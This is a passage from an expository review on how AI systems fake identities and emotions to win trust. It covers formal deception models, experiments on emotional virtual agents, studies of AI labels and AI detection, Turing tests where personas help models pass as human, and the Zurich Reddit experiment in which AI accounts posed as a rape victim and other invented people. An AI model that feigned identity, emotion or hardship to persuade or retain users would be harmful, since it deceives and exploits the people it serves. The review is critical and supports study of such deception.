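
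### When an emotional display is evidence

None of these games involves emotion. In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions help people convince others that they will keep promises and carry out threats. As Collins (2012) summarises it in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, guilt can stop people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger can make them punish a cheat even when they lose by doing so. Others will trust such a person only if they can recognise these feelings, and Frank argues that they can because displays of emotion are hard to fake. If anyone could look sincere at will, cheats would do so, and people would stop taking sincere looks seriously.

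*The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* (Koliofotis, 2021) describes the same emotion as producing both the display and the cooperative behaviour, so a person cannot suppress the behaviour without changing the display. BayesACT has no such link between display and behaviour, because its agents choose their conduct and tone separately.

Cost can also keep a display honest, even without a common cause. Suppose that being believed is worth $b$ to the sender, and that the display costs an honest sender $c_h$ and a dishonest one $c_d$. The display separates the two if

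$$c_h<b<c_d$$

When a machine can produce any display at almost no cost, $c_d$ is close to zero and a deceiver gains from using the display whenever being believed is worth anything at all. In the earlier friend and scrooge example, one warm message raised the listener's belief in "friend" from 0.20 to about 0.99. Now suppose that the listener knows that a share $q$ of scrooges copy the friend's message exactly, and that other scrooges never send anything like it. Then

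$$\Pr(\text{friend}\mid\text{warm message})=\frac{0.20}{0.20+0.80\,q}$$

If one scrooge in ten pretends, the belief rises only to 0.71. If half of them do, it rises to 0.33, and if all of them do, it stays at 0.20 and the message provides no evidence. Real friends lose as much credibility as pretenders. Readers of a debt forum will be less likely to believe someone who really got out of debt once they know that bots tell the same story.

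People may be slow to adjust their estimate of $q$. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* cites Truth-Default Theory, which holds that people normally assume others are telling the truth. That assumption makes sense if most displays are honest, but it benefits anyone who can produce many false ones.

Frank's argument was always weaker for text, because people can also type "I'm so sorry" without feeling anything. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (2017), a review of experiments on emotional expressions, extends the argument to claims of hardship, such as a look of despair. The companion chatbot's weariness is also a claim of hardship, but a written one. A human friend who answers at three in the morning, night after night, gives up time and sleep, whereas a chatbot gives up nothing. The woman might reasonably take such attention as evidence of care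 from a person, but it is hardly any evidence from a chatbot. Better evidence would be something that costs the company money, such as helping her to cancel as soon as she says that she is worn out.

### Software that warns the target

Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, turned deception into a procedure a program can run. Their deceiver, Donald, works out what the questioner, Ivan, would conclude from each possible answer and looks for one that leads to the false belief he wants. He then estimates his chance of success by multiplying three numbers: how much Ivan trusts him, how well he can read that trust, and how confident he is in his model of Ivan's mind. A cautious Donald tries to deceive only if the result is at least 0.75, while a reckless one needs only 0.25.

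Suppose Donald is selling an unsafe car with old brakes, and Ivan believes that new brakes would make it safe. In one of the published runs, the three numbers are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, so Donald puts his chance of deceiving Ivan at only 0.26. Being cautious, he admits that the brakes are old. But Ivan is sceptical and believes only people he trusts at a level of 0.75 or more. He trusts Donald less than that, so he decides that the brakes must be new and concludes that the car is safe. Sarkadi and colleagues call this "unintended deception".

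The result assumes that a listener who distrusts a claim believes its opposite. If Ivan instead ignored the answer, as the sceptical seller ignored the buyer's choice of fruit, he would still not know whether the car was safe. Warnings should therefore tell people to check claims elsewhere, because a warning such as "this system may be lying" could lead them to believe the opposite of something true.

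The model leaves open how a program would measure trust or skill. In *Inside Deception*, a paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues start from signals that software could detect more directly. They propose a program that imitates a fallible human observer and warns when someone may be manipulating it. Of the 21 factors they list as helping deceivers, five mainly hide the truth, six create false beliefs and ten push people into acting without thinking. They work out formulas for repetition and urgency.

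For urgency, they borrow a measure of time pressure:

$$TP=J\,\frac{T_r-T_a}{T_r}$$

$T_r$ is the time a person needs, $T_a$ is the time they have, and $J$ converts the result to a rating scale. If the woman needs 30 minutes to think about a family plan and the chatbot says the offer ends in five, the shortfall is 25/30, or about 8 on a scale of 0 to 10. The formula works the same way for scarce goods. An invented deadline creates as much pressure as a real one if she believes it, so the program also has to check for signs that the limit is artificial.

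The formula for repetition is less convincing. It combines the number of messages, their spread over time and the number of channels:

$$\text{exposure}=\frac{\sum (t-\bar t)^2\times n^2\times c}{m\,(t_{\max}-t_{\min})}$$

Here $n$ is the number of messages, $c$ the number of channels, $m$ the number of sending times $t$, and $\bar t$ their average. With time in hours, three messages from one channel score 3 if they are sent an hour apart and 72 if they are sent a day apart. The score keeps rising as the gaps widen, but Masters and colleagues cite research which found that spacing increased belief only up to a point. They also cite evidence that each further repetition adds less, which the formula does not reflect.

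They also name trust, ego, guilt and greed as triggers but give no formulas for them. These triggers matter most for the companion chatbot, which appeals to the woman's pride in being the strong one and to her guilt about letting others down.

### What each model leaves out

| Model | Emotion | Culture | Suspicion | Target's own role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesACT | Central, on three scales | Measured by surveys | None | Uncertain and open to change |
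| Aleph-IPOMDP | None | None | Alarm when no known type fits | Fixed |
| Sarkadi and colleagues | None | None | Level of trust and a sceptical or credulous profile | Fixed |
| Masters and colleagues | As pressure to act | None | Software warns the target | Not represented |

The differences partly reflect an old division between disciplines. In *Can Emotionality and Rationality be Reconciled?*, a reply to Frank and others, Smith-Lovin (1993) observed that economists use emotion narrowly, to solve commitment problems, while sociologists treat it as a basic part of social life. BayesACT comes from the sociological side. The Aleph-IPOMDP can detect that something is wrong only if it already knows how each ordinary type behaves.

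BayesACT could supply the messages and behaviour that people expect from a fellow sufferer or a friend, and an alarm could check whether a whole conversation fits any of these expectations. Alon, Barnby and colleagues suggest a similar check on the output of language models, though they have not built one. A single sad message from the companion chatbot would pass, but a long record in which it sends sad messages only when the woman mentions cancelling might not, because real friends have bad days at other times too.

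Altercasting could still get past the comparison of expected and actual rewards. In the Aleph-IPOMDP, the receiver's idea of a fair return is assumed to stay the same. But someone who has come to see herself as the strong one expects to give more than she gets. When the chatbot takes more than it gives, her losses match what she now expects, so the comparison does not trigger the alarm.

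## Testing whether identity and emotional display change what people do

The simulated deceivers faced other programs, whose designers had built them to follow the shared expectations. A person might ignore those expectations when dealing with a machine, or might find a machine warm without acting any differently. Researchers have tested these possibilities mostly with laboratory games. Most of the games predate large language models, and their machines were simple scripts, some with an animated face.

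### Do people judge machines by the same rules?

Affect control theory's impression equations come from ratings of people acting on other people. *Predicting Affective Impressions in Human-Computer Interaction* (Shank, Hammond and Sajjad, 2025) tested whether the equations also predict how people see a machine after it acts. First, 151 Americans rated well-known technologies on the three EPA scales. The researchers then paired each technology with the human identity whose ratings were closest, so a spam bot was paired with a womanizer. Another 405 people read sentences such as "A spam bot disappoints a person" and rated the actor. The 55 pairs and four behaviours produced 220 impressions of machines and 220 of people.

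A second study used eight conversational technologies, including Siri and a Twitter bot. Either the technology or a person acted on the other, with behaviours ranging from listening to threatening. The table shows how often the equations' predictions came within one point of people's ratings.

| Who is being rated | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human acting on a person | 86% | 61% | 87% |
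| Technology acting on a person | 66% | 56% | 77% |
| Conversational technology acting on a person | 68% | 68% | 67% |
| Conversational technology that a person acts on | 64% | 95% | 57% |

In the first study, the equations were significantly less accurate for machines than for humans on evaluation and activity, but not on potency. Shank and colleagues chose the one-point margin because it is the smallest step with its own label, such as the step from "slightly" to "quite". Accuracy drops to about 35% for machines and 45% for humans with a half-point margin, and rises above 90% for both with a two-point margin.

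An estimate that is off by one point can still distinguish a friend from a scrooge, because their evaluations differ by nearly five points in the ratings that Asghar and Hoey used. But a professor and a student are too close in evaluation and activity to be distinguished on either. A high success rate can also be misleading. Shank and colleagues suggest that the 95% success rate may arise because talking to a device hardly changes how strong it seems. If so, predicting almost no change would have worked just as well.

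Participants read about machines rather than interacting with them, and the other party was always described only as "a person". The list of technologies left out ChatGPT and its competitors. Shank and colleagues think the theory may fit these newer systems better because the systems seem more human, but have not tested this.

### Which partners people say they would trust

The equations' weaker performance on evaluation matters, because evaluation seems to be the scale that people rely on most when they decide whether to cooperate. Khan and Hoey (2017), in *How Different Identities Affect Cooperation*, asked people online whether they would cooperate or compete with 27 partners in prisoner's dilemmas. They picked the identities from an existing dictionary so that they covered a wide range on all three scales. Just over 1,000 people answered each question. A selection of the results:

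| Partner | Evaluation | Would cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Father | 1.84 | 83% |
| Neighbour | 1.35 | 75% |
| Mistress | 0.09 | 72% |
| Auditor | −0.97 | 65% |
| Spy | −0.05 | 42% |
| Scrooge | −1.36 | 29% |
| Bully | −1.77 | 23% |
| Scoundrel | −1.64 | 20% |

Each additional point on the evaluation rating was associated with about 14 percentage points more cooperation. The potency and activity ratings added little. Together, the three ratings and their products explained 80% of the variance in cooperation rates.

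That 80% describes differences between 27 averages. Individual answers are much harder to predict, because people disagreed about nearly every partner. A calculation that is not in the paper, but uses its published rates, suggests that the partner's identity accounts for about 14% of the variance in individual answers, and the EPA terms for about 11%. A designer could use such figures to choose a persona that works well on average, but they would be little help in predicting how a particular user will respond.

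There are also exceptions. People rate a mistress and a spy as almost equally good, yet 72% would cooperate with the mistress and only 42% with the spy. People know things about spies that the three scales do not capture, which is the objection Joseph and Morgan raised. The payoffs may also have contributed. Khan and Hoey randomly assigned each identity one payoff table, so the spy question involved weeks in jail and the mistress question involved losing money. They found no consistent effect of payoffs overall, but their design cannot separate the effect of any single identity from the effect of its payoffs.

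The choices were hypothetical, so respondents lost nothing by claiming to trust their father. About 95% of them were men, and more than half were between 18 and 24. The researchers recruited them through one author's online contacts.

Even so, the results differ from those of the earlier simulation. In Asghar and Hoey's game, a target that sees itself as a friend cooperates about 90% of the time, even with a scrooge. Only 29% of Khan and Hoey's respondents said they would cooperate with a scrooge. They answered as themselves, and most people probably see themselves as less extreme than the model's friend. If their real choices are similar to their answers, a deceiver would gain more from merely seeming nice than the simulation suggests, without changing how the target sees itself.

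### A BayesACT bot among students

In *Grounding Social Interaction with Affective Intelligence*, Jung, Hoey and colleagues (2016) observed the actual choices of seventy students from an artificial intelligence course, who played games of 12 to 18 rounds. In each round, a player either took 1 point or gave the other player 2. Each point was an entry in a draw for $20 gift cards.

The researchers told the students that all their opponents were human, but three of the four kinds of opponent were bots. One played tit-for-tat. Another cooperated three times and then always defected. The third ran BayesACT, which took its starting beliefs from the students' own ratings of themselves, their opponents and the two moves. According to the technical report, *Grounding social interactions with affective intelligence in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, the bots paused before each reply to seem human.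 The researchers dropped eight students whose ratings suggested that they had not taken the task seriously.

| Opponent | Student's points | Opponent's points | Student's late cooperation | Opponent's late cooperation | Student's evaluation of opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 24.1 | 26.0 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| BayesACT bot | 27.1 | 22.2 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.4 |
| Tit-for-tat bot | 27.7 | 27.0 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 2.2 |
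| Bot that turns after three rounds | 15.9 | 22.3 | 0.09 | 0.00 | −1.9 |

In the late rounds, from the tenth on, students cooperated about as often with the BayesACT bot as with each other and rated it about as nice. Jung and colleagues take this as a sign of human-like play.

The bot's own moves were less human. It still cooperated in 69% of the late rounds, when students playing each other cooperated in only about half, and its opponents found this easy to exploit. It also had little time to plan deception. The technical report gives its planning time as five seconds in one place and one second in another, whereas the simulated robot began to deceive regularly only with about 30 seconds. The students therefore played against an agent that mostly followed the norms.

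The bot that cooperated three times and then defected was closer to a false friend. The players exchanged no emotional messages, so it conveyed its false identity only through its moves. It beat its opponents by 22.3 points to 15.9, but it earned less than tit-for-tat and less than students averaged when they played each other.

Judging from the scores, victims cooperated with this bot about five times per game, or for roughly two rounds after it stopped cooperating. Its strategy would have worked better in a shorter game. If victims made all five cooperative moves at the start, the bot would stay ahead of a player in steady mutual cooperation until about the seventh round. A fraud that needs only one payment is closer to the short game, while a companion app that depends on monthly renewals is closer to the long one.

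The students' ratings of themselves also varied with the opponent. They put their own potency at −0.1 after playing the bot that turned on them, compared with 1.2 after another student and 1.7 after tit-for-tat. They put their own evaluation at 0.7 after playing the BayesACT bot, which many of them had exploited, compared with 1.5 after another student. The researchers report no significance tests for these differences. The direction of the differences fits the impression equations, as in the example of the professor and the student. But no opponent tried to cast the students in a role, so the ratings are at most indirect evidence for altercasting.

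### The same moves with a different face

To isolate the effect of an emotional display, researchers have to keep the agent's other behavior constant. *Reverse Appraisal* (De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, 2011) did this with two animated characters, Ethan and William. Both played a fixed sequence of five moves, then tit-for-tat for the remaining 20 rounds. They differed only in their bodies and facial expressions.

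In the first experiment, one character smiled when he and the participant had both cooperated and looked angry when the participant exploited him. The other character showed no emotion. People cooperated with the expressive character in 34% of rounds and with the blank-faced one in 24%. Most of this difference came from people who played with the blank-faced character first. They cooperated with him in 26% of rounds and then with the expressive character in 39%. For people who played in the opposite order, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. De Melo and colleagues compare this to the effect of a good cop who follows a bad one.

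In the second experiment, the expressive character smiled after exploiting the player and looked angry after the player exploited him. People cooperated with him in 23% of rounds, as often as with the blank face. Whether a smile makes people cooperate therefore depends on what the character is smiling about.

De Melo and colleagues explain this by reverse appraisal. A person's emotion reflects how an event bears on their goals, so an observer can infer the goals from the emotion. In the first experiment, people thought the expressive character wanted mutual cooperation (rated 4.9 out of 7) much more than he wanted to be exploited (2.5). They also thought the blank-faced character preferred cooperation, though by a smaller margin (4.6 to 3.5), so they could evidently guess some of his goals from the game itself.

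Terada, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions*, turned this idea into equations. An observer tries to infer an angle $\theta$ that describes how much the other player cares about each side's payoff:

$$U(\theta)=\cos\theta\; r_{\text{self}}+\sin\theta\; r_{\text{other}}$$

At 0°, the player cares only about their own payoff, and at 45° they weigh both equally. The observer updates after each round:

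$$p(\theta\mid \text{move, face, outcome})\propto p(\text{move}\mid\theta)\;p(\text{face}\mid\theta,\text{outcome})\;p(\theta)$$

The middle term is based on the assumption that people smile at outcomes they value. If mutual cooperation gives both players 6 points, and exploiting someone gives the exploiter 10 and the victim nothing, a selfish player values exploitation at 10 and mutual cooperation at 6, while a player at 45° values exploitation at 7.1 and mutual cooperation at 8.5.

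The model also has a setting for how strongly differences in value affect facial expressions. If we set it to 1 for illustration, a smile after mutual cooperation is about 55 times as likely to come from the caring player as from the selfish one. A smile after exploitation is about four times as likely to come from the selfish player.

Terada and colleagues tested the model on existing data from 711 people, who had each played 20 rounds against a scripted partner. The partner was either generous or extortionate, and it showed cooperative, competitive or neutral facial expressions. The model's estimates correlated at 0.36 with people's final ratings of the partner's reputation and at 0.42 with how likely they thought the partner was to cooperate. The estimates therefore account for only about 13% and 18% of the variance in what people inferred.

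When the researchers ran the model on these games, cooperative expressions made an extortionate partner seem more caring. The script faked an identity by displaying concern for the other player while following an exploitative strategy. The modelled observer is deceived because it assumes that facial expressions follow from preferences, much as the BayesACT listener assumes that warm messages come from friends. An agent can take advantage of this assumption just by looking pleased after mutual cooperation and sorry after exploiting someone.

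Choosing the wrong emotion can be harmful. In *Improving Humanness of Virtual Agents and Users' Cooperation through Emotions* (Ghafurian, Budnarain and Hoey, 2019), 117 people played 25 rounds against a virtual woman called Aria, who retaliated only after two defections in a row. For one group, her facial expressions and remarks followed a psychological theory of what triggers each emotion. A second group saw emotions chosen at random, and a third saw none.

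People rated the Aria with fitting emotions as warmer and deeper than the expressionless one, and as more mature and rational than the one with random emotions. They also cooperated with her significantly more than with the random Aria, but not significantly more than with the expressionless one.

### When people believe that their partner is human

In the experiments with Ethan and William, it was not entirely clear whether people thought a program or another person controlled the face. In *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions* (2013), de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale varied this belief. They told some participants that the character was a "computer agent" and others that it was another participant's avatar. To make the second story believable, a server made everyone in that group wait for each other. All participants actually faced the same program.

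In the first experiment, participants played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The cooperative character smiled after mutual cooperation and looked sorry after exploiting the player, while the competitive one did the reverse. In the second experiment, participants sold phones to a buyer who made the same series of offers to everyone. The buyer either looked angry after some of the participant's offers or stayed neutral, and the researchers measured how many of a possible 760 points the participant gave up between the first and last rounds.

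| | Told it was a computer | Told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, cooperative expressions | 64% | 73% |
| Cooperation, competitive expressions | 54% | 55% |
| Points conceded to an angry buyer | 167 | 287 |
| Points conceded to a neutral buyer | 157 | 102 |

In both experiments, facial expressions had a significant effect only on people who thought they were dealing with a person. De Melo and colleagues conclude that emotional displays have more influence when people attribute them to a human.

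That conclusion requires a direct comparison of the two effects, because one effect can be significant and the other not even when they hardly differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperative expressions raised cooperation by 18 points with a supposed person and by 10 with a computer. *People's Biased Decisions to Trust and Cooperate with Agents that Express Emotions*, an account of the same experiment by the same researchers, reports this comparison, and the difference was far from significant (p = 0.49). The experiment therefore doesn't show that the effects differ, though with only 84 people in the analysis, it could easily have missed a real difference.

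The negotiation provides better evidence. Anger gained the buyer about 185 points from people who thought the buyer was human and about 10 from those who thought it was a computer. The paper reports no test of this difference either. A rough calculation from its published means and t statistics gives a difference of 176 points, with a standard error of about 74 to 82, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The same statistics imply that only about a dozen people faced the angry "human", which makes the size of the effect very uncertain.

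Anger may depend more than cooperative expressions do on people believing their partner is human. De Melo and colleagues explain that people infer from anger that the other side has high demands and may walk away. People might not expect a scripted computer to walk away in anger, but even a program can follow a cooperative expression with more cooperation in the next round. If this explanation is right, telling people they are dealing with an AI would protect them better against feigned anger than against feigned goodwill.

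These programs could only show a few fixed expressions. A current language model can give detailed reasons for the emotion it displays and respond to what the user says, so it might have more influence, even on people who know it is an AI. The near-zero effect of an angry computer in 2013 is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot would have little effect.

### Kind words under a human or an AI label

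Newer experiments with language models tell participants that a written reply came from a human or an AI, sometimes falsely. Comparing responses under the two labels shows how much of the reply's emotional effect depends on who people think wrote it.

In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked people to describe a complex situation they were dealing with, then showed them a reply written by either a person or Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot. The researchers varied what they told recipients about the reply's source. The AI's replies made people feel more heard and understood, but replies from either source did worse if people thought an AI had written them. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* adds that when the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by both, so the AI's better replies made up for the penalty of its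 label.

Rubin and colleagues (2025) also gave people replies to their own emotional experiences under human and AI labels. According to the summary in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), replies labelled as AI seemed less empathic, mainly because people no longer believed that the writer shared their feelings or cared about them. Many people were also willing to wait much longer for a human reply instead of getting one from an AI immediately.

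Believing that AI helped write a message can make it seem as unempathic as believing that AI wrote all of it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) presented medical advice as written by a human, an AI, or a human with AI. People rated the "human" advice as more empathic than the other two, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and saw no difference between those two. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) report a related finding from an experiment in which an AI had written every reply. The more strongly people suspected that AI had edited a reply presented as human, the less empathic they found it.

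Festor and colleagues found a weaker effect. They took 100 pieces of advice for a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4, and varied the authorship label independently of the true author. In their first experiment, the label made no significant difference among the 641 people in the final sample. But the researchers had excluded another 288 people who could not correctly recall their instructions, so the label was evidently easy to overlook.

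In the second experiment, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added an icon of a person or a robot. This time, the 500 participants rated advice with a human label higher on overall quality (3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.60) and on whether the author seemed to share the friend's feelings (3.41, compared with 3.08).

Ratings of whether the author recognised the friend's feelings and whether the author wanted to help also favoured the human label, but these differences did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance. The actual author affected quality ratings more than the label did. GPT-4's advice averaged 4.05, and the human advice averaged 3.46.

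One reason for the smaller label effect may be that Festor and colleagues asked people to judge advice about an imaginary break-up, while Yin and colleagues and Rubin and colleagues gave people replies about their own lives. Whether a writer really shares a feeling probably matters more when the feeling is the reader's own. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study people who needed empathy at the time. They also selected the most human-sounding texts from each source, which may have made the AI label less noticeable or less believable.

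Across the experiments, a clear AI label somewhat reduces a message's emotional effect but leaves much of it intact. Knowing that the companion chatbot was software would probably have made its kindness a little less moving to the sleepless woman. The bot in the debt forum avoids this reduction because its readers think it is a person. Unless they notice that it is an AI, it can benefit from both the human label and the AI's skill with words.

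Most of these experiments measured how people rated a message, and a reader can find a message moving without doing what it asks. Wenger and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour by letting people choose whether a human or an AI comforted them. In their first study, 152 people imagined 20 painful situations, such as a father's sudden death. For each, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and received a reply that really came from that source. Across four studies, one of which used participants' own experiences, people chose humans significantly more often but rated the AI's replies higher when they chose the AI.

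In this design, people rated the source they had just chosen, so their ratings may partly reflect whether they like AI. Five student assistants wrote the human replies in the first two studies, and they may not reply as well as a friend would. However, the third study used highly rated human replies, some from trained crisis responders, and the pattern was the same.

The preference for humans offers some protection when people know whether they are choosing a human or an AI and a human is available. It helps less late at night, when a chatbot may be the only option. People may also care less about what they are talking to once a conversation has begun. The compassion study cites research in which people benefited emotionally from opening up in a 25-minute conversation, whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI.

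## Testing whether people notice a false identity

An "AI" label can only weaken a message if readers see it. Readers of the debt forum see no label, so they have to work out from the posts who is writing. They can make two mistakes, missing that the author is an AI and believing that the author is a single mother who used a loan app to clear her debts.

These mistakes often occur together, but each can occur alone. If an employee of the lender wrote the posts, readers would be right that a person was typing but still wrong about the mother. Someone who knows that "Grandpa Brian" is an AI account may still think that a real man lived the life it describes. Most of the experiments below measure only whether people fail to recognize the AI.

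### Measuring detection

A reader who flags every bot on a forum has achieved nothing if he also flags every human. Researchers therefore need two figures. The hit rate is the share of AIs that people label as AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of humans that they label as AI. The sensitivity index d′ ("d prime") combines them:

$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

$H$ is the hit rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A judge who flags 84% of AIs and 16% of humans scores about 1 − (−1), or about 2. A more suspicious judge who flags 98% of AIs and 50% of humans also scores about 2, because he is just as good at telling them apart. Someone who flags 60% of each catches most of the AIs but scores 0, because he flags humans just as often.

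### Teammates whom nobody had reason to suspect

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), Yan, Jin and colleagues put people into groups of three for a ten-minute text chat. The groups ranked supplies for surviving a winter plane crash, debated whom a self-driving car should spare, or invented a film plot. Some groups were entirely human, while others included one or two AI agents with ordinary first names, which either encouraged their teammates or argued with them. Participants expected to work with other participants and were not told beforehand that some teammates could be AI agents. The 786 participants then judged both of their teammates, giving 1,572 judgments.

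| Teammate | Labelled AI | Labelled human | Not sure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 217 (31.7%) | 358 (52.3%) | 110 (16.1%) | 685 |
| Human | 245 (27.6%) | 495 (55.8%) | 147 (16.6%) | 887 |

After a small standard correction to both rates, the hit rate of 31.7% converts to a z-score of −0.476 and the false-alarm rate of 27.6% to −0.593. The difference, d′, is 0.117, with a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.257, which includes zero. The totals include "not sure" answers, but leaving them out raises d′ only to about 0.125.

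The interval allows for a slight ability to detect AI, but too little to be of much practical use. At its upper end, people who wrongly flag 28% of humans would correctly flag 37% of AIs. AIs made up 44% of the judged teammates, and when participants labelled a teammate as AI, they were right 47% of the time. Participants did rate the AIs as slightly less human than people (5.10 compared with 5.40 on a seven-point scale), a statistically reliable difference. Their labels partly followed how human and trustworthy a teammate seemed to them, but those impressions were a poor guide to which teammates were AIs.

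The agents' manner had a much larger effect on trust. Participants' trust ratings averaged 5.57 for supportive agents, 4.87 for contrarian ones, and 5.47 for human teammates. But supportive agents were no easier or harder to detect. In groups with two humans and one AI, d′ was −0.068 for supportive agents and 0.017 for contrarian ones, with zero well inside both intervals.

Yan and colleagues also conclude that participants were poor at detection overall and that no group of them was skilled at it. The evidence for this is weaker, because each participant judged only two teammates, which is too few to show whether someone is good at the task. Knowing more about AI had no significant relationship with accuracy, but the study could have missed a benefit for the same reason.

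### Clues that people misread

When participants explained why they suspected a teammate, they mentioned quick replies, repetition, scripted-sounding text and disagreement. They were less likely to suspect teammates who answered slowly or wrote in a conversational style. But slow replies and a conversational style were both associated with AI teammates when other features of the chat were held constant, although the evidence on speed was not reliable within the mixed groups. The agents also used a more varied vocabulary, a more positive tone and fewer function words, such as "the" and "of".

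A statistical model that used these features did far better than people. It identified the AI in 95.3% of the mixed groups it was tested on, compared with the third expected from guessing. Its area under the curve was 0.983, which means it would rate a randomly chosen AI as more likely to be artificial than a randomly chosen human about 98% of the time.

The model had an advantage over participants because it learned from chats labeled with the correct answers. Yan and colleagues tested it on groups it had not seen, but the agents in those groups followed the same instructions as the agents in the training chats. Agents with other instructions might leave different clues. The result therefore shows that the chats contained usable clues, but it does not show how well the model would work on an unfamiliar bot.

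Asking a general-purpose AI to judge is no substitute for such training. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested nine AI models on recordings of spoken conversations. The models were right 45% of the time on average, and the best reached 63%. Human judges were right 73% of the time, so people may find it easier to recognise a machine by its voice than by its text, but the speech systems and the text agents differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison.

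### The same model with and without a persona

Participants in Yan and colleagues' experiment had no warning, whereas judges in a Turing test know that a machine is present. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) uses a version in which a judge exchanges text messages with a human and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the human. The main experiments involved 284 people and 1,023 games of up to five minutes.

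Jones and Bergen tested two of the models with two sets of instructions. The basic set told the model to convince the judge that it was human, and supplied facts about the game and recent news. The other set added a persona, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. A later replication used 15-minute games and only the persona instructions.

When a judge chooses between two partners and has no preference for one side of the screen, d′ is $\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{share correct})$. The last two columns are not in the paper and were calculated from the published results with this formula.

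| System and length of game | Judge picked the machine, no persona | Judge picked the machine, persona | d′, no persona | d′, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, 5 minutes | 36% | 73% | 0.53 | −0.86 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, 5 minutes | 38% | 56% | 0.42 | −0.22 |
| GPT-5, 15 minutes | not tested | 59% | | −0.33 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, 15 minutes | not tested | 56% | | −0.20 |
| ELIZA, 5 minutes | 23% | | 1.03 | |

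ELIZA is a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, and its low score shows that most judges were paying attention. A negative d′ means judges noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-4.5 with its persona matched the judges' idea of a human better than the humans did.

The persona made GPT-4.5 twice as likely to win, although both versions were prompted to pass for human. Jones and Bergen infer that the language models could not easily work out on their own which behaviour would seem human. The persona's effect also fits the models of inferred identity described earlier, in which listeners look for a particular kind of person behind a message, because a slangy, introverted teenager is easier to recognise than a human in general.

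Two features of the design favoured the persona. Jones and Bergen chose it because it had performed best in a preliminary test of five prompts and seven models, so an average persona would probably help a model less. The human players had to be themselves, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have done as well as the model if they too had played a slang-using 19-year-old.

Sharing a background with the human player may help judges spot the AI. When undergraduates had to tell a fellow student from LLaMa with a persona, they picked LLaMa as the human in 45% of games, compared with 65% among online workers. The students could ask about campus life and current slang. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 with a persona over a fellow student 69% of the time.

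Most judges looked for signs of a human in the kinds of conversation that language models imitate well. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in half, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful. Judges identified humans and models most accurately when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions, but few did so, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

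In the Finnish study *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role instructions. They expected it to struggle because everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. Of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the machine for the human and three were undecided.

Segersven and Henttonen measure accuracy on a scale from −1 (every answer wrong) to 1 (every answer right). When judges relied on language, they scored −0.35, often because they took colloquial Finnish as proof of a human author. They scored 0.14 when they looked for memories, tastes and feelings, and 0.29 when they tested known limits of language models.

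The final score was 0.03, which counted as a pass because it did not differ significantly from zero. With only 36 judges, though, the 95% interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, so the judges' true accuracy could be as high as two in three. This makes the experiment weaker evidence than Jones and Bergen's.

Segersven and Henttonen say the test measures whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social group. They cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model could use the slang but could not describe fear convincingly. A model may therefore easily answer a general question about feelings, while a climber who has felt that fear can tell a real account from a vague one. By the same reasoning, people who have been in debt might be the best judges of the bot in the forum, though they are also the people it is most likely to harm.

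### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

All of these participants knew they were in a study, but between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the researchers reviewed AI-written replies for harmful or unethical content, then posted them from dozens of accounts.

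The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* lists some of the identities they claimed, including a male rape victim who played down his trauma, a domestic violence counsellor, and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. Another bot searched users' profiles so that the replies could be tailored to each user.

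These identities worked as evidence. It is easy to dismiss a stranger's claim that a certain kind of assault does little lasting harm, but much harder when he writes that it happened to him. The researchers checked for harmful content before posting, but they evidently did not count the invented identities as harmful, so the review did not stop them.

The researchers measured persuasion by counting "deltas", which forum users award to comments that change their minds. Their draft abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reported that the AI comments did better than human ones. According to iAfrica, the draft also stated that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

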